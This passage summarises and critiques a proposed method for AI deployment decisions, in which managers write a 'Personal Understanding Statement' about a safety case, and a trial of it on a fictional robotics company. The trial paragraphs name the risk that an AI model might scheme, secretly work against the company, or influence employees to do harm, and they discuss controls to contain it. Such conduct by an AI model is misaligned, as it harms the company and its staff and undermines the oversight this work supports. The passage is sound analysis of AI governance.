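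In the second part, the "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make this decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of an alternative. For each, the decision-maker has to show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. Suggested tests include defending the case without help from AI and responding to a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI system.

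A manager doesn't have to understand everything and may rely on a specialist's understanding, but must say why that trust is justified. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. For the braking system, it could be acceptable for a manager not to know how the verifier works if someone else has checked the proof, but not knowing that the proof assumes a dry road would be a reason to withhold approval.

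Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people. The company wanted to use the AI model Gemini 2.5, and the team had to consider whether the model might scheme, or secretly work against the company. Google DeepMind had published a safety case about this risk, but it covered only Google's internal use and severe harm, which the team took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

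The team therefore limited the proposal to a coding agent for product developers and added controls. It eventually replaced the decision to deploy with a less critical one, whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Comparing the case with guidance on human insiders also showed that the team had not considered whether the AI might influence employees to do harm.

These are useful discoveries, but the trial is weak evidence that the method improves decisions. The team included people who had developed the method, and nobody compared it with a careful review of an ordinary safety case. Barrett and colleagues designed the tests of personal understanding but did not give them to anyone. In a large company, a chief executive may rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive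 could show that this whole chain of trust is justified.
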